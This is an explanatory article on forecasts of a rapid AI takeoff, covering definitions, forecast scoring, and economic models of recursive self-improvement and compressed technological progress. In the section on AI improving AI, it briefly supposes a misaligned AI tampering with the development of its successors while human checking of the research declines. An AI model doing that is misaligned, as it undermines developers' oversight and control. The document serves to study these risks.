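# Predictions of Crisis from a Sudden Rise of Artificial Intelligence, and How Forecasters Have Judged Them

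## What a sudden rise of AI means, and how a forecast is judged

Some researchers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to improve so quickly at some point that people will face serious problems they did not foresee and cannot handle in time. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design even better machines. Other researchers think people who hold this view overestimate what a laboratory can do alone, or how quickly things change outside it. People on all sides have published forecasts with dates and probabilities, and some of those dates have now arrived.

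The worry is that AI could advance faster than people can respond. A problem that a legislature could solve in five years becomes a crisis if the legislature has only five months. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that AI that speeds up AI research may do little for technical safety research, deliberation inside the company, or society's ability to understand and react, all of which keep people safe. Larger jumps from one released model to the next would also remove the chance to learn from the harm that moderately capable systems do.

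### Four separate questions

The question "Will AI take the world by surprise?" combines at least four questions: when a given capability will first exist, how fast progress will be after that, how quickly the capability will spread into ordinary use, and how much harm will follow.

An invented example shows how far the answers can come apart. Anna expects a machine that can do any office job by 2029, and she expects hospitals, courts and insurers to spend the next twenty years working out how to use it. Boris expects no such machine before 2055, but he thinks that when it comes it will go from competent assistant to something far beyond any human scientist within a few months. Ask the two of them when AI will match people, and Anna sounds like the alarmist. Ask whether institutions will have time to adjust, and Boris is the one losing sleep. (Neither has yet said anything about harm. Anna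 might think her slow machine will do a great deal of it, and Boris might think his fast one will be benign.)

Real forecasters disagree in this way too. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about extinction now expect human-level AI very soon, but expect it to transform the physical world very slowly after that. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of the field for the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation. Language models drafted most of its text, and the researchers checked it. The survey distinguishes when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is deployed in widely used products, and from when it begins to measurably affect productivity, jobs or security. So a computer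 scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

The blogger Scott Alexander is unusually careful about this. In *My AI Opinions* he gives a separate set of probabilities for each step:

| Event | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | by 2027 | by 2034 | by 2045 |
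| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | within 3 years of that | within 10 years | no figure |
| AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | within 1 year | within 4 years | within 10 years |
| Humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | within 3 years | within 10 years | within 50 years |

The second and third rows matter more than the dates in the first. Alexander's middle guess is four years for the step up to genius and ten for the spread into half of all knowledge work, so in most of the futures he imagines, AI surpasses every human expert while firms are still installing the earlier version. Employment statistics would therefore be the wrong signal for a government to wait for. The last row is the least reliable, as he admits, because he got it by roughly multiplying some of the others.

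Harm could come before any of these steps. Sarma and colleagues note that systems much less general than humans could be dangerous in cybersecurity, biology or persuasion. If capability grows quickly inside a laboratory while deployment lags, outsiders will see little of what is coming.

### The terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) loosely means AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, but more specific definitions vary. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work". One common survey question asks about machines that can carry out most professions as well as a typical person, while a stricter standard requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually everything. The choice of definition changes forecasts by decades. In one 2023 survey of AI researchers, Sarma and colleagues report, the median dates for human-level machine intelligence and for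 the full automation of labour were 69 years apart. Uneven ability also makes it harder to judge how close a system is to AGI. A system that beats people in 80% of fields may be very close or very far, depending on what the other 20% are.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. *Takeoff*, a chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, distinguishes timelines, which concern when advanced AI arrives, from takeoff speed, which concerns what happens afterwards. Forecasters have measured that speed in different ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the clock time from human-level AI to superintelligence, with "fast" meaning minutes to days. Tom Davidson, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could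 automate all of them. Cotra prefers to measure how many years of progress, at the old human pace, physical technologies such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft make in each calendar year. By her measure, a very fast takeoff would not show up at first, because the progress would be in software, but centuries' worth of technology would then arrive within months.

The term "slow takeoff" is misleading, and "continuous" is a better word. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used "slow takeoff" to mean that the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, which is slow only compared with the minutes or days Bostrom described. *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* adds that a smooth path could well finish at an earlier date than an abrupt one, because the AI at each stage helps build the next.

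Its opposite is a *discontinuity*, a jump in a measured trend equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, measures the size of the jump in years. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. At the old rate those 200 units would have taken a century. They took five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts counts anything from 10 to 100 years as moderate and anything above that as large. It estimates that nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in the energy that a given weight of explosive releases. Progress can also be very fast without a discontinuity, provided it keeps to its trend. The best chess programs improved enormously between 1984 and 2018, but AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years.

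*Recursive self-improvement* is a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Ord uses the term broadly, for everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and he includes cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) complain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that writers use the phrase inconsistently, some for any technology that contributes to its own improvement and others only for full automation. An *intelligence explosion* is recursive self-improvement that raises capability at an escalating rate. Cunningham and colleagues reserve that phrase for a mathematical model in which capability goes to infinity in finite time. Two people who expect the same AI progress over the next five years can therefore disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is likely, because they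 define it differently.

A *bottleneck* could stop the loop. This is an input whose scarcity limits progress however plentiful the other inputs are. Cunningham and colleagues list human labour, data, and computing power for training, for experiments and for running the AI researchers themselves. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, two for people to think and write code and eight for computers to run the experiments. AI that does the human part instantly shortens the project to eight weeks, a speed-up of 1.25 times. A cleverer AI could shorten it further only by finding a way to learn the same thing from fewer experiments. Much of the argument about takeoff is over whether AI could do that.

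*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology into use in firms, governments and daily life. It has its own bottlenecks, including regulation, liability and the time it takes to reorganise an office.

### What a probability commits a forecaster to

A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance expects about one in ten of the things she rates at 10% to happen. A single outcome is therefore very little evidence of whether she was right. If the event occurs, she may have been wrong, or this may have been the one in ten. Judging her probabilities requires comparing many forecasts with how often the events happened, and a forecaster whose probabilities match those frequencies is *well calibrated*. A well-calibrated forecast can still be useless. Someone who gives the local yearly average as the chance of rain every day will be well calibrated, but won't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

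The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and the score rewards both calibration and willingness to move away from the average. A 10% forecast scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

Honesty gives the best expected score under this rule, but when it comes to rare events the reward for it is small. Take a large set of dangers, each with a true chance of 10%. A forecaster who says 10% every time will average 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. One who says 1% every time will average about 0.098. The second forecaster is understating the danger tenfold, and it costs her less than a hundredth of a point per question, so it would take well over a hundred questions before the scores reliably separated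 the two. Nobody has a hundred resolved questions about AI catastrophe. (And for the worst of those catastrophes, nobody would be left to do the scoring.)

Published forecasts are usually given as a *median*, the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. Suppose nine people estimate the chance of a disaster, and four say 1%, one says 5% and four say 60%. The median is 5%, though only one person gave that answer, and it would still be 5% if the four highest estimates rose to 99%. Real panels can split nearly as widely. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30%. A single person's median date also leaves out the spread. Alexander's median was 2034, but he also gave dates of 2027 and 2045.

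A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of one thing assuming another. Suppose Anna puts the chance of AGI before 2040 at 50% and the chance of catastrophe, if AGI comes, at 10%, while Boris puts them at 10% and 50%. Both arrive at a 5% chance of catastrophe by that route, but Anna should want policies that prepare for AGI, which she considers likely, while Boris should want policies that prevent it, though he considers it unlikely. Conditional forecasts can also show whether a decision would help, which a single overall probability cannot. *About FRI* lists conditional policy forecasts among the Forecasting Research Institute's main lines of work.

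Conditional forecasts also help because a forecast can change what it describes. If a government acts on a warning and no crisis comes, the forecaster looks foolish even though her warning was useful. Predicting "a crisis by 2030 if nobody slows down" protects her from that, but the forecast can't be scored if somebody does slow down.

### Who makes the forecasts

*Superforecasters* are generalists with a proven record on short-run questions, which tournaments can score within months or a few years. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives an average Brier score of 0.166 for individual superforecasters and 0.259 for ordinary forecasters. Pooling the forecasts within each group improved these scores to 0.146 and 0.195. Short-run scores cannot show whether the skill carries over to unprecedented events decades away.

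AI researchers know the technology, but most have no record as forecasters. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding whose expertise should count for more, which is one reason to survey more than one group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public.

Prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold pool the estimates of many volunteers or bettors, and they respond to news much faster than an annual survey can. They also have to define "AGI" in a way that a referee can check, and such a definition is usually narrower and easier to meet. This alone probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those from surveys.

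Other forecasters, including Cotra, Davidson and the AI Futures Project, build mathematical models of computing power, research effort and automation. These models are especially useful because critics can see exactly which assumptions to dispute. But the results tend to depend mostly on assumptions that nobody can yet measure, such as how far AI can take over research tasks.

Company leaders see unreleased systems, and their firms invest enormous sums based on what they believe. But they also have products to sell and investors to reassure, and Sarma and colleagues observe that the firms investing the most are often the ones making the boldest claims about timing. Their investment is therefore weak evidence for their forecasts.

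No one in these groups has a track record on AGI itself, because AGI has not arrived under any agreed definition. Judging them means looking at their forecasts on shorter-term questions whose outcomes are now known, and at the reasons they give.

### Five views

Five positions dominate the argument, and they part company at different points among the four questions.

- AI that improves AI will bring an abrupt jump in capability, too quick for anyone outside the laboratory, and perhaps inside it, to respond.
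- Even without such a jump, AI will squeeze decades of scientific and technological progress into a few years, and many separate crises will land on institutions at once.
- Progress will be very fast but continuous, so weaker systems will transform the world, and give warning, before the most powerful ones exist.
- AI will spread slowly, as electricity and other general technologies did, because firms, regulators and workers set the pace whatever the laboratories achieve.
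- Catastrophe is unlikely, in the judgement of most generalist forecasters, who put its probability far below the figures common among people worried about AI.

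## The view that AI improving AI will bring an abrupt jump

Good presented the original form of this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965, often dated 1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and people would soon be far behind. Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He called it the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

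The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its popular name in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA symposium. He forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He allowed for several routes, including computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the brain. Vinge had little doubt that if machines could match human intelligence, more intelligent ones would soon follow. His forecast had not come true by 2023, and Good's guess that an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist before 2000 was also wrong. These misses are only weak evidence against the argument itself, which is about how fast AI would improve once machines could design it.

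A machine that designs a slightly better machine might find the next improvement twice as hard and the one after that harder still, in which case the improvements would eventually stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, addressed this problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He argued that the outcome depends on the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra thinking a mind gets back when it spends its thinking on building better minds. He looked for evidence in human evolution, among other places. Human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet people can do vastly more with them, which suggested to him that the returns to a better brain had not fallen off steeply. This evidence is weak because it comes from a single species, and from natural selection rather than a research team. Yudkowsky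 wanted people on every side to write down their return curves so that they could use historical evidence to rule some out.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom expressed the same idea as a fraction, in which the rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals the design effort put into it divided by the difficulty of improving it. At first, people supply most of the effort. Past a point he called the crossover, the system itself supplies most of it, so the effort grows with the system's ability. Improvement then speeds up unless the difficulty grows as quickly. He also worried about the political consequences, because a project only months ahead of its rivals might gain an unassailable lead.

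By 2026, people at AI companies were making the argument too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) presents it to policymakers. Its twenty-two authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They are more cautious than Good, who wrote "unquestionably". They think AI could take over most AI research within a few years and that this could set off an explosion, but they consider the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed.

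### The argument in steps

Put together, these writers are committed to something like this:

1. AI research is intellectual work, and AI will become able to do all or nearly all of it as well as the best people.
2. The companies that build AI will use it for this work, and their computers can run far more AI researchers than they could ever hire.
3. This workforce will produce better AI, which at once becomes a larger or cleverer workforce.
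4. Each improvement adds more research ability than the next improvement requires, even though ideas get harder to find.
5. Nothing else that research needs, such as computing power, data or time, stops the loop until AI is far beyond people.
6. So AI will go from matching its makers to far surpassing them within months or a few years, before anyone else can respond.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of one). On a benchmark of research tasks, AI models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, so ten trillion tokens a day would supply the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers that leading companies employ now. The estimate assumes that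 an expert-level AI would need no more computing power than today's models do, and that the company would devote all the computing power it now uses for running models to research.

Each round of improvement could also be quick, because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately. Better chips need factories that take years to build, so most of the recent literature is about a *software* intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips stays roughly fixed.

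Nobody claims that AI can improve AI without people yet. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, people at the leading laboratories still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure in August 2026. How much AI already speeds up the rest of the work is an empirical question.

Chan and colleagues give an example of why society might not keep up. AI could help design viruses and vaccines equally well, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one recipient at a time. Inside the company, people would check less and less of the research, and an AI whose goals differed from its makers' could tamper with the development of its successors. Chan and colleagues also admit that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much overall, because experiments,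 supply chains and regulation all take time.

### A model of the loop

Whether each improvement pays for the next is a question economists had already studied in other fields, because research in most of them needs more and more people to keep up the same rate of progress. Their standard equation is

dA/dt = c · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it is improving, L is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, but if λ is 0.5, progress is only 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 1, the percentage growth rate the same team can achieve halves each time A doubles.

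While people do the research, L depends on hiring. If hiring stops, percentage growth fades for any β above zero.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, and let A measure how cheaply an AI researcher runs. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, so L is proportional to A. Replacing L with kA, where k is another constant, gives

dA/dt = c · k^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

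growth rate = constant × A^(λ−β)

Everything now depends on whether λ is bigger than β.

- If λ is bigger, growth gets faster as A rises. On paper, A reaches infinity at a definite date.
- If they are equal, the growth rate never changes, and A grows exponentially.
- If λ is smaller, growth fades. AI still improves, but every doubling takes longer than the last.

For example, if the first doubling takes 12 months and λ−β is 0.2, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes only 0.87 times as long. The first four doublings take 12, 10.4, 9.1 and 7.9 months. Because the times keep shrinking by the same factor, even an endless series of doublings would take a finite time, 12 / (1 − 0.87), or about 93 months, which is less than eight years.

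If λ−β is −0.2 instead, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before (12 months, 13.8, 15.8, 18.2 and so on), so the total time has no limit. The table shows how long A takes to grow about a thousandfold (ten doublings), and then to do so again and again.

| λ−β | First thousandfold | Second thousandfold | Third thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.8 years | 17 months | 4 months |
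| 0 | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 20 years | 81 years | 323 years |

A difference of 0.4 in the exponent separates four months from three centuries. This model is worrying for a government because so little of the difference shows early on. After four years, A has doubled about five times in the runaway case, exactly four times in the exponential case and a little over three times in the fading one. With noisy data, it would be hard to tell which of the three was happening. The runaway curve is also smooth, with no discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense. It would look like a jump mainly to people who had expected the earlier pace to continue.

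### Whether the returns are high enough

Researchers usually report the ratio λ/β, which they call *r*, or the returns to research effort. Above 1, the loop runs away.

Much of this work comes from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson wrote one of its two main papers, and Davidson and Thomas Houlden wrote the other, both in 2025. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares their figures with those of Ege Erdil and colleagues, who studied computer chess, and of Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied several areas of AI.

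| Source | Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several fields of software | none | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below it. The evidence leans towards an explosion but is far from establishing one.

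Even if r is above 1, the jump could be modest, since r falls as software approaches its limits. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Three years of progress in one would be extremely disruptive, but much less drastic than Good's prediction that machines would leave people far behind.

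Chan and colleagues work through a faster case. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's central estimates gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so λ−β is 0.39 and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Software improvements currently double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. From that starting point, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months, and the progress that now takes a year would take five weeks.

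A λ of 1.40 is odd, however, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. The usual assumption is that crowding makes the rate less than double. With λ set to 1 and the ratio of λ to β unchanged, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. That is still very fast, so the odd value casts more doubt on the data than on the conclusion.

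Chan and colleagues list other reasons for doubt. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of people who had published in a field, which is crude. A more serious problem is that all these estimates come from years when computing power was growing enormously, so some of the apparent return on new ideas may be a return on more chips. Tadepalli reports that Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations, and could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of the training run. If the supply of chips had not grown over those years, much of that progress might not have happened.

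Some errors could instead make the estimates understate AI progress. Most of the estimates leave out improvements made after an AI model's initial training. They also treat a cleverer researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one, more capable AI would add more to research than estimated.

### Whether researchers can replace computing power

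So far the model has left out the time it takes to run experiments. A million extra AI researchers may add little if they all have to wait for the same computers.

Economists describe this with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can stand in for another. Lorries and drivers have a σ near zero, because ten drivers with one lorry deliver hardly more than one driver does. A high σ means plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. Economists can estimate σ from how buyers respond to prices. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, and firms respond by using 2% more computing per worker, σ is 2.

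If σ is above 1, extra researchers can keep raising total research effort even with a fixed stock of chips, but if it is below 1, effort has a ceiling. For example, if σ is 0.5 and computing has a weight of a quarter in the formula, an infinite number of AI researchers would raise research effort only fourfold. Progress might be four times faster for a while, then slow down as ideas got harder to find.

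Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at four companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They collected wages, staff numbers and computing costs for 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 observations. Over that time computing became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, the data give a σ of 2.58, which would mean that researchers could replace computing power quite easily and that an intelligence explosion would be possible.

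They then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models rather than raw computing power. Those models kept growing, so although each calculation became cheaper, each full-size experiment became more expensive, and its price rose faster than wages. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers can't make up for a shortage of experiments. Algorithms that use less computing power wouldn't help either, because they make the large models and the experiments cheaper in the same proportion. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improved, and in that case human researchers could have set one off without any help from AI.

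The same data therefore lead to opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as an experiment. The second estimate is less reliable. Companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI had spent one-third as much on research as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of full-size experiments, one of the estimate's two inputs, never changed. They acknowledge that the figure "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

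People who expect an explosion reply that researchers can learn about large models from small ones, and Chan and colleagues note that some such extrapolation already works. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is just as informative, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu answer that a fixed thousandfold advantage raises the ceiling without removing it. To remove it, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments for as long as the explosion lasted.

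According to *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), better hardware and higher spending together increase the supply of computing power nearly fourfold a year. But the largest training runs have also been growing about fourfold a year, so the number of full-size experiments a company can run has probably not changed much.

### How long each turn of the loop takes

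Ord has a different objection, about the infinity in the runaway case. The equation assumes continuous feedback, so any improvement in software immediately makes the AI researchers slightly more productive. But real AI improves in steps, because someone has to design a new model, train it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*.

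He proves this by supposing that every turn of the loop takes at least three months. Only a finite number of turns can then happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability on that date is finite, however large the gains. For capability to become infinite, infinitely many turns must fit into a finite time, so the turns must keep getting shorter, and fast enough. If they take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit, and capability is still finite on every date. If the first turn takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into two years.

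The gains must also add up without limit, but each can be smaller than the last. Shortening each round of the loop matters far more than improving what it produces.

The most explosive version of the model requires generation times to approach zero, which Ord thinks is very unlikely. AI can rewrite the software tools around an AI system in seconds, but those gains soon run out if the system itself stays the same. Better training methods take months to produce gains, and a successor to the most advanced chip-making technology would take decades.

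Hardly anyone who uses these models expects infinite progress, though, and the warning doesn't depend on it. With a fixed generation time, progress can still be faster than exponential if the gain from each generation grows quickly enough. Ord finds this sequence plausible: steady growth at human speed, acceleration as AI takes over the research, steady growth at a much higher machine speed, and finally a plateau. Genewein and colleagues similarly expect progress to follow an S-shaped curve, but say nobody knows when it will start to level off. Ord also points out that AI research running at a constant ten times its old speed would bring a decade of progress every year, which would be dangerous even without an explosion.

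The time it takes to train each new generation of software makes the pace in the 17-month calculation look harder to achieve. A doubling every 4.5 months is about 2.7 doublings a year, so ten times that pace is about 27. Large training runs can now take three months or more. If each generation took three months, there would be four a year, and each would have to deliver nearly seven doublings, making it about a hundred times as efficient as the last. Otherwise, most of the improvement would have to come from changes that don't require a full training run, such as further training of an existing model, or training runs would have to become much shorter. Chan and colleagues suggest both possibilities, and say it is unclear how far either can go.

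The proof also implies that past data cannot confirm an explosion early, because whether capability reaches infinity at a finite date depends on the whole future course of the loop. Suppose that some measure of AI capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after that. This is faster than exponential growth, but if the pattern continued, capability would still never reach infinity at a finite date. Ord therefore suggests that governments require companies to report their generation times, which can at least be measured.

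### More AI researchers or better ones

Letting A stand for efficiency has a further problem. Doubling efficiency gives a company twice as many AI researchers, each exactly as clever as before. Ord says this would be better described as a labour explosion.

Tadepalli, an economist at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks the usual model is implausible for the same reason. It implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency* is how much useful work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

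An explosion requires AI to do every research task and also to become more efficient. If research consists of a hundred tasks and AI can do ninety of them, people still have to do the other ten, and their speed eventually limits progress, however efficient AI becomes at the rest. If AI can do all hundred but takes as much computing power to run as before, the same chips have to cover more work, the number of AI systems doing research doesn't grow, and progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

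This replaces the single r with two ratios, both of which have to be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the rate at which AI gets cheaper at a fixed standard of work by the rate at which laboratories have been adding researchers, and gets 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses the evaluation organisation METR's measurements of time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. He then counts only the part of the growth in time horizons that came from better software, a little under half. This gives a ratio of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

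On these figures, AI is learning new research tasks faster than an explosion requires, and its running costs are falling at almost exactly the required rate. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both ratios were above 1 in 49% of the draws, and the efficiency ratio was the lower of the two in 80%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the input ranges he chose to span the published evidence.

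The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. An explosion occurred in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of the rate range from about 9% a year, counting only gains that don't depend on scale, to more than threefold a year. Companies could narrow this range considerably by publishing what it costs them to reach a fixed level of performance with each new model.

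Tadepalli's model omits two things that would move its result in opposite directions. The only computing power it includes is what the AI researchers themselves run on, so the 49% doesn't account for Whitfill and Wu's worry about experiments. The model also treats an AI's having better judgement than any human about which research is worth doing only as a gain in efficiency on that one task. Several people who expect a sudden jump think it would come from that kind of judgement.

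## The view that compressed progress will bring many crises at once

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper for Forethought, the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI that could do research would speed up science and engineering in general, not just AI research. They argue that the speedup would be enough to fit a century of technological progress into ten years. New weapons, new ways to hold power and new moral questions would arrive together instead of decades apart, and people would have to make hard-to-reverse decisions about them. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the self-accelerating software loop about even odds, but they don't think their conclusion depends on it.

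### The last century in ten years

If everything people discovered and invented between 1925 and 2025 had come by 1935, physicists would have discovered nuclear fission in mid-1926 and tested an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War would have lasted seven months. The Cuban missile crisis would have begun in late 1928, and people would have walked on the moon in mid-1929. The missile crisis would have been over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that even a 24-hour deadline would have pushed the government into a course "filled with far more risks".

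The danger comes from technology speeding up while human thought and conversation do not. If those had also run ten times faster, history would have been the same, only quicker. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining the century at its normal pace, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Institutions are slow partly because people are slow and partly because institutions follow fixed schedules. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held its meeting on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, perhaps partly because the agency has to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. Institutions also learn by trial and error, often over a human lifetime. AI advisers could help, but someone would still have to read the advice, believe it and persuade colleagues.

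Some sciences would speed up more than others, because mathematics and computational biology need few physical experiments, while particle physics and drug development need many. Protections that depend on clinical trials could therefore fall behind dangers that don't.

### From research labour to a century of progress

MacAskill and Moorhouse start their calculation with how much thinking AI can do. When they wrote, the price of running an AI of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running AI was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would allow the number of AI researchers to grow 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4%.

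At that rate, if AI did 1% as much research as people do, it would do 25% as much a year later and six times as much the year after that. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably match the total human contribution to research within twenty years, and quite possibly within ten. Their decade of compressed progress begins soon after that.

They then make two forecasts for the ten years after parity. In the cautious forecast, power shortages have stopped training runs from growing, there is no software feedback loop, and other improvements have slowed. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade. (They write ten billion at one point, but ten million matches their table and the arithmetic.) In the aggressive forecast, effort keeps growing 25-fold a year.

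To estimate how much research effort must grow to fit a century of progress into a decade, they apply the growth equation from the software models to technology as a whole, with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. Making progress ten times faster takes 21.5 times as much research effort. Ideas also get harder to find ten times as quickly, so effort then has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. The total increase in research effort is therefore roughly 620-fold.

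This assumes that research consists entirely of thinking. To allow for laboratories and equipment, they estimate that thinking makes up 70% of what goes into research, and assume that the other 30% doesn't grow. That raises the required increase to about 7,400-fold, which they round up to 10,000-fold.

| | Growth in research effort over the decade |
|---|---|
| Needed for a century of progress, if research is all thinking | about 600-fold |
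| Needed, with their allowance for physical inputs | 10,000-fold |
| Cautious forecast | 10 million-fold |
| Aggressive forecast | 100 trillion-fold |

Diminishing returns remove much of the seemingly enormous margin. Even if research consisted only of thinking, the ten-million-fold increase would, by their own estimate, produce only a little more than three centuries of progress.

A bigger weakness is that their formula for combining thinking with equipment sets the elasticity of substitution, σ, at exactly 1, so enough extra thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories. If σ were 0.5, with the same 70% weight on thinking, an infinite number of AI researchers would multiply research effort by only 3.3. Technological progress would then be about two and a half times as fast as now, well short of ten times. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider another harsh case, which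 they credit to the economist Phil Trammell, where additional researchers gradually run out of useful work to do in parallel. Under the cautious forecast, progress then becomes about 13 times faster, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that in this version "the case no longer seems clear".

They have three replies to the worry about physical limits. Progress in mathematics, computing and simulation could raise the average even if medicine did not advance. AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work designing each experiment and analysing the results. People, and later robots, could also run far more experiments. The last reply is the most important because running more experiments would increase the scarce input.

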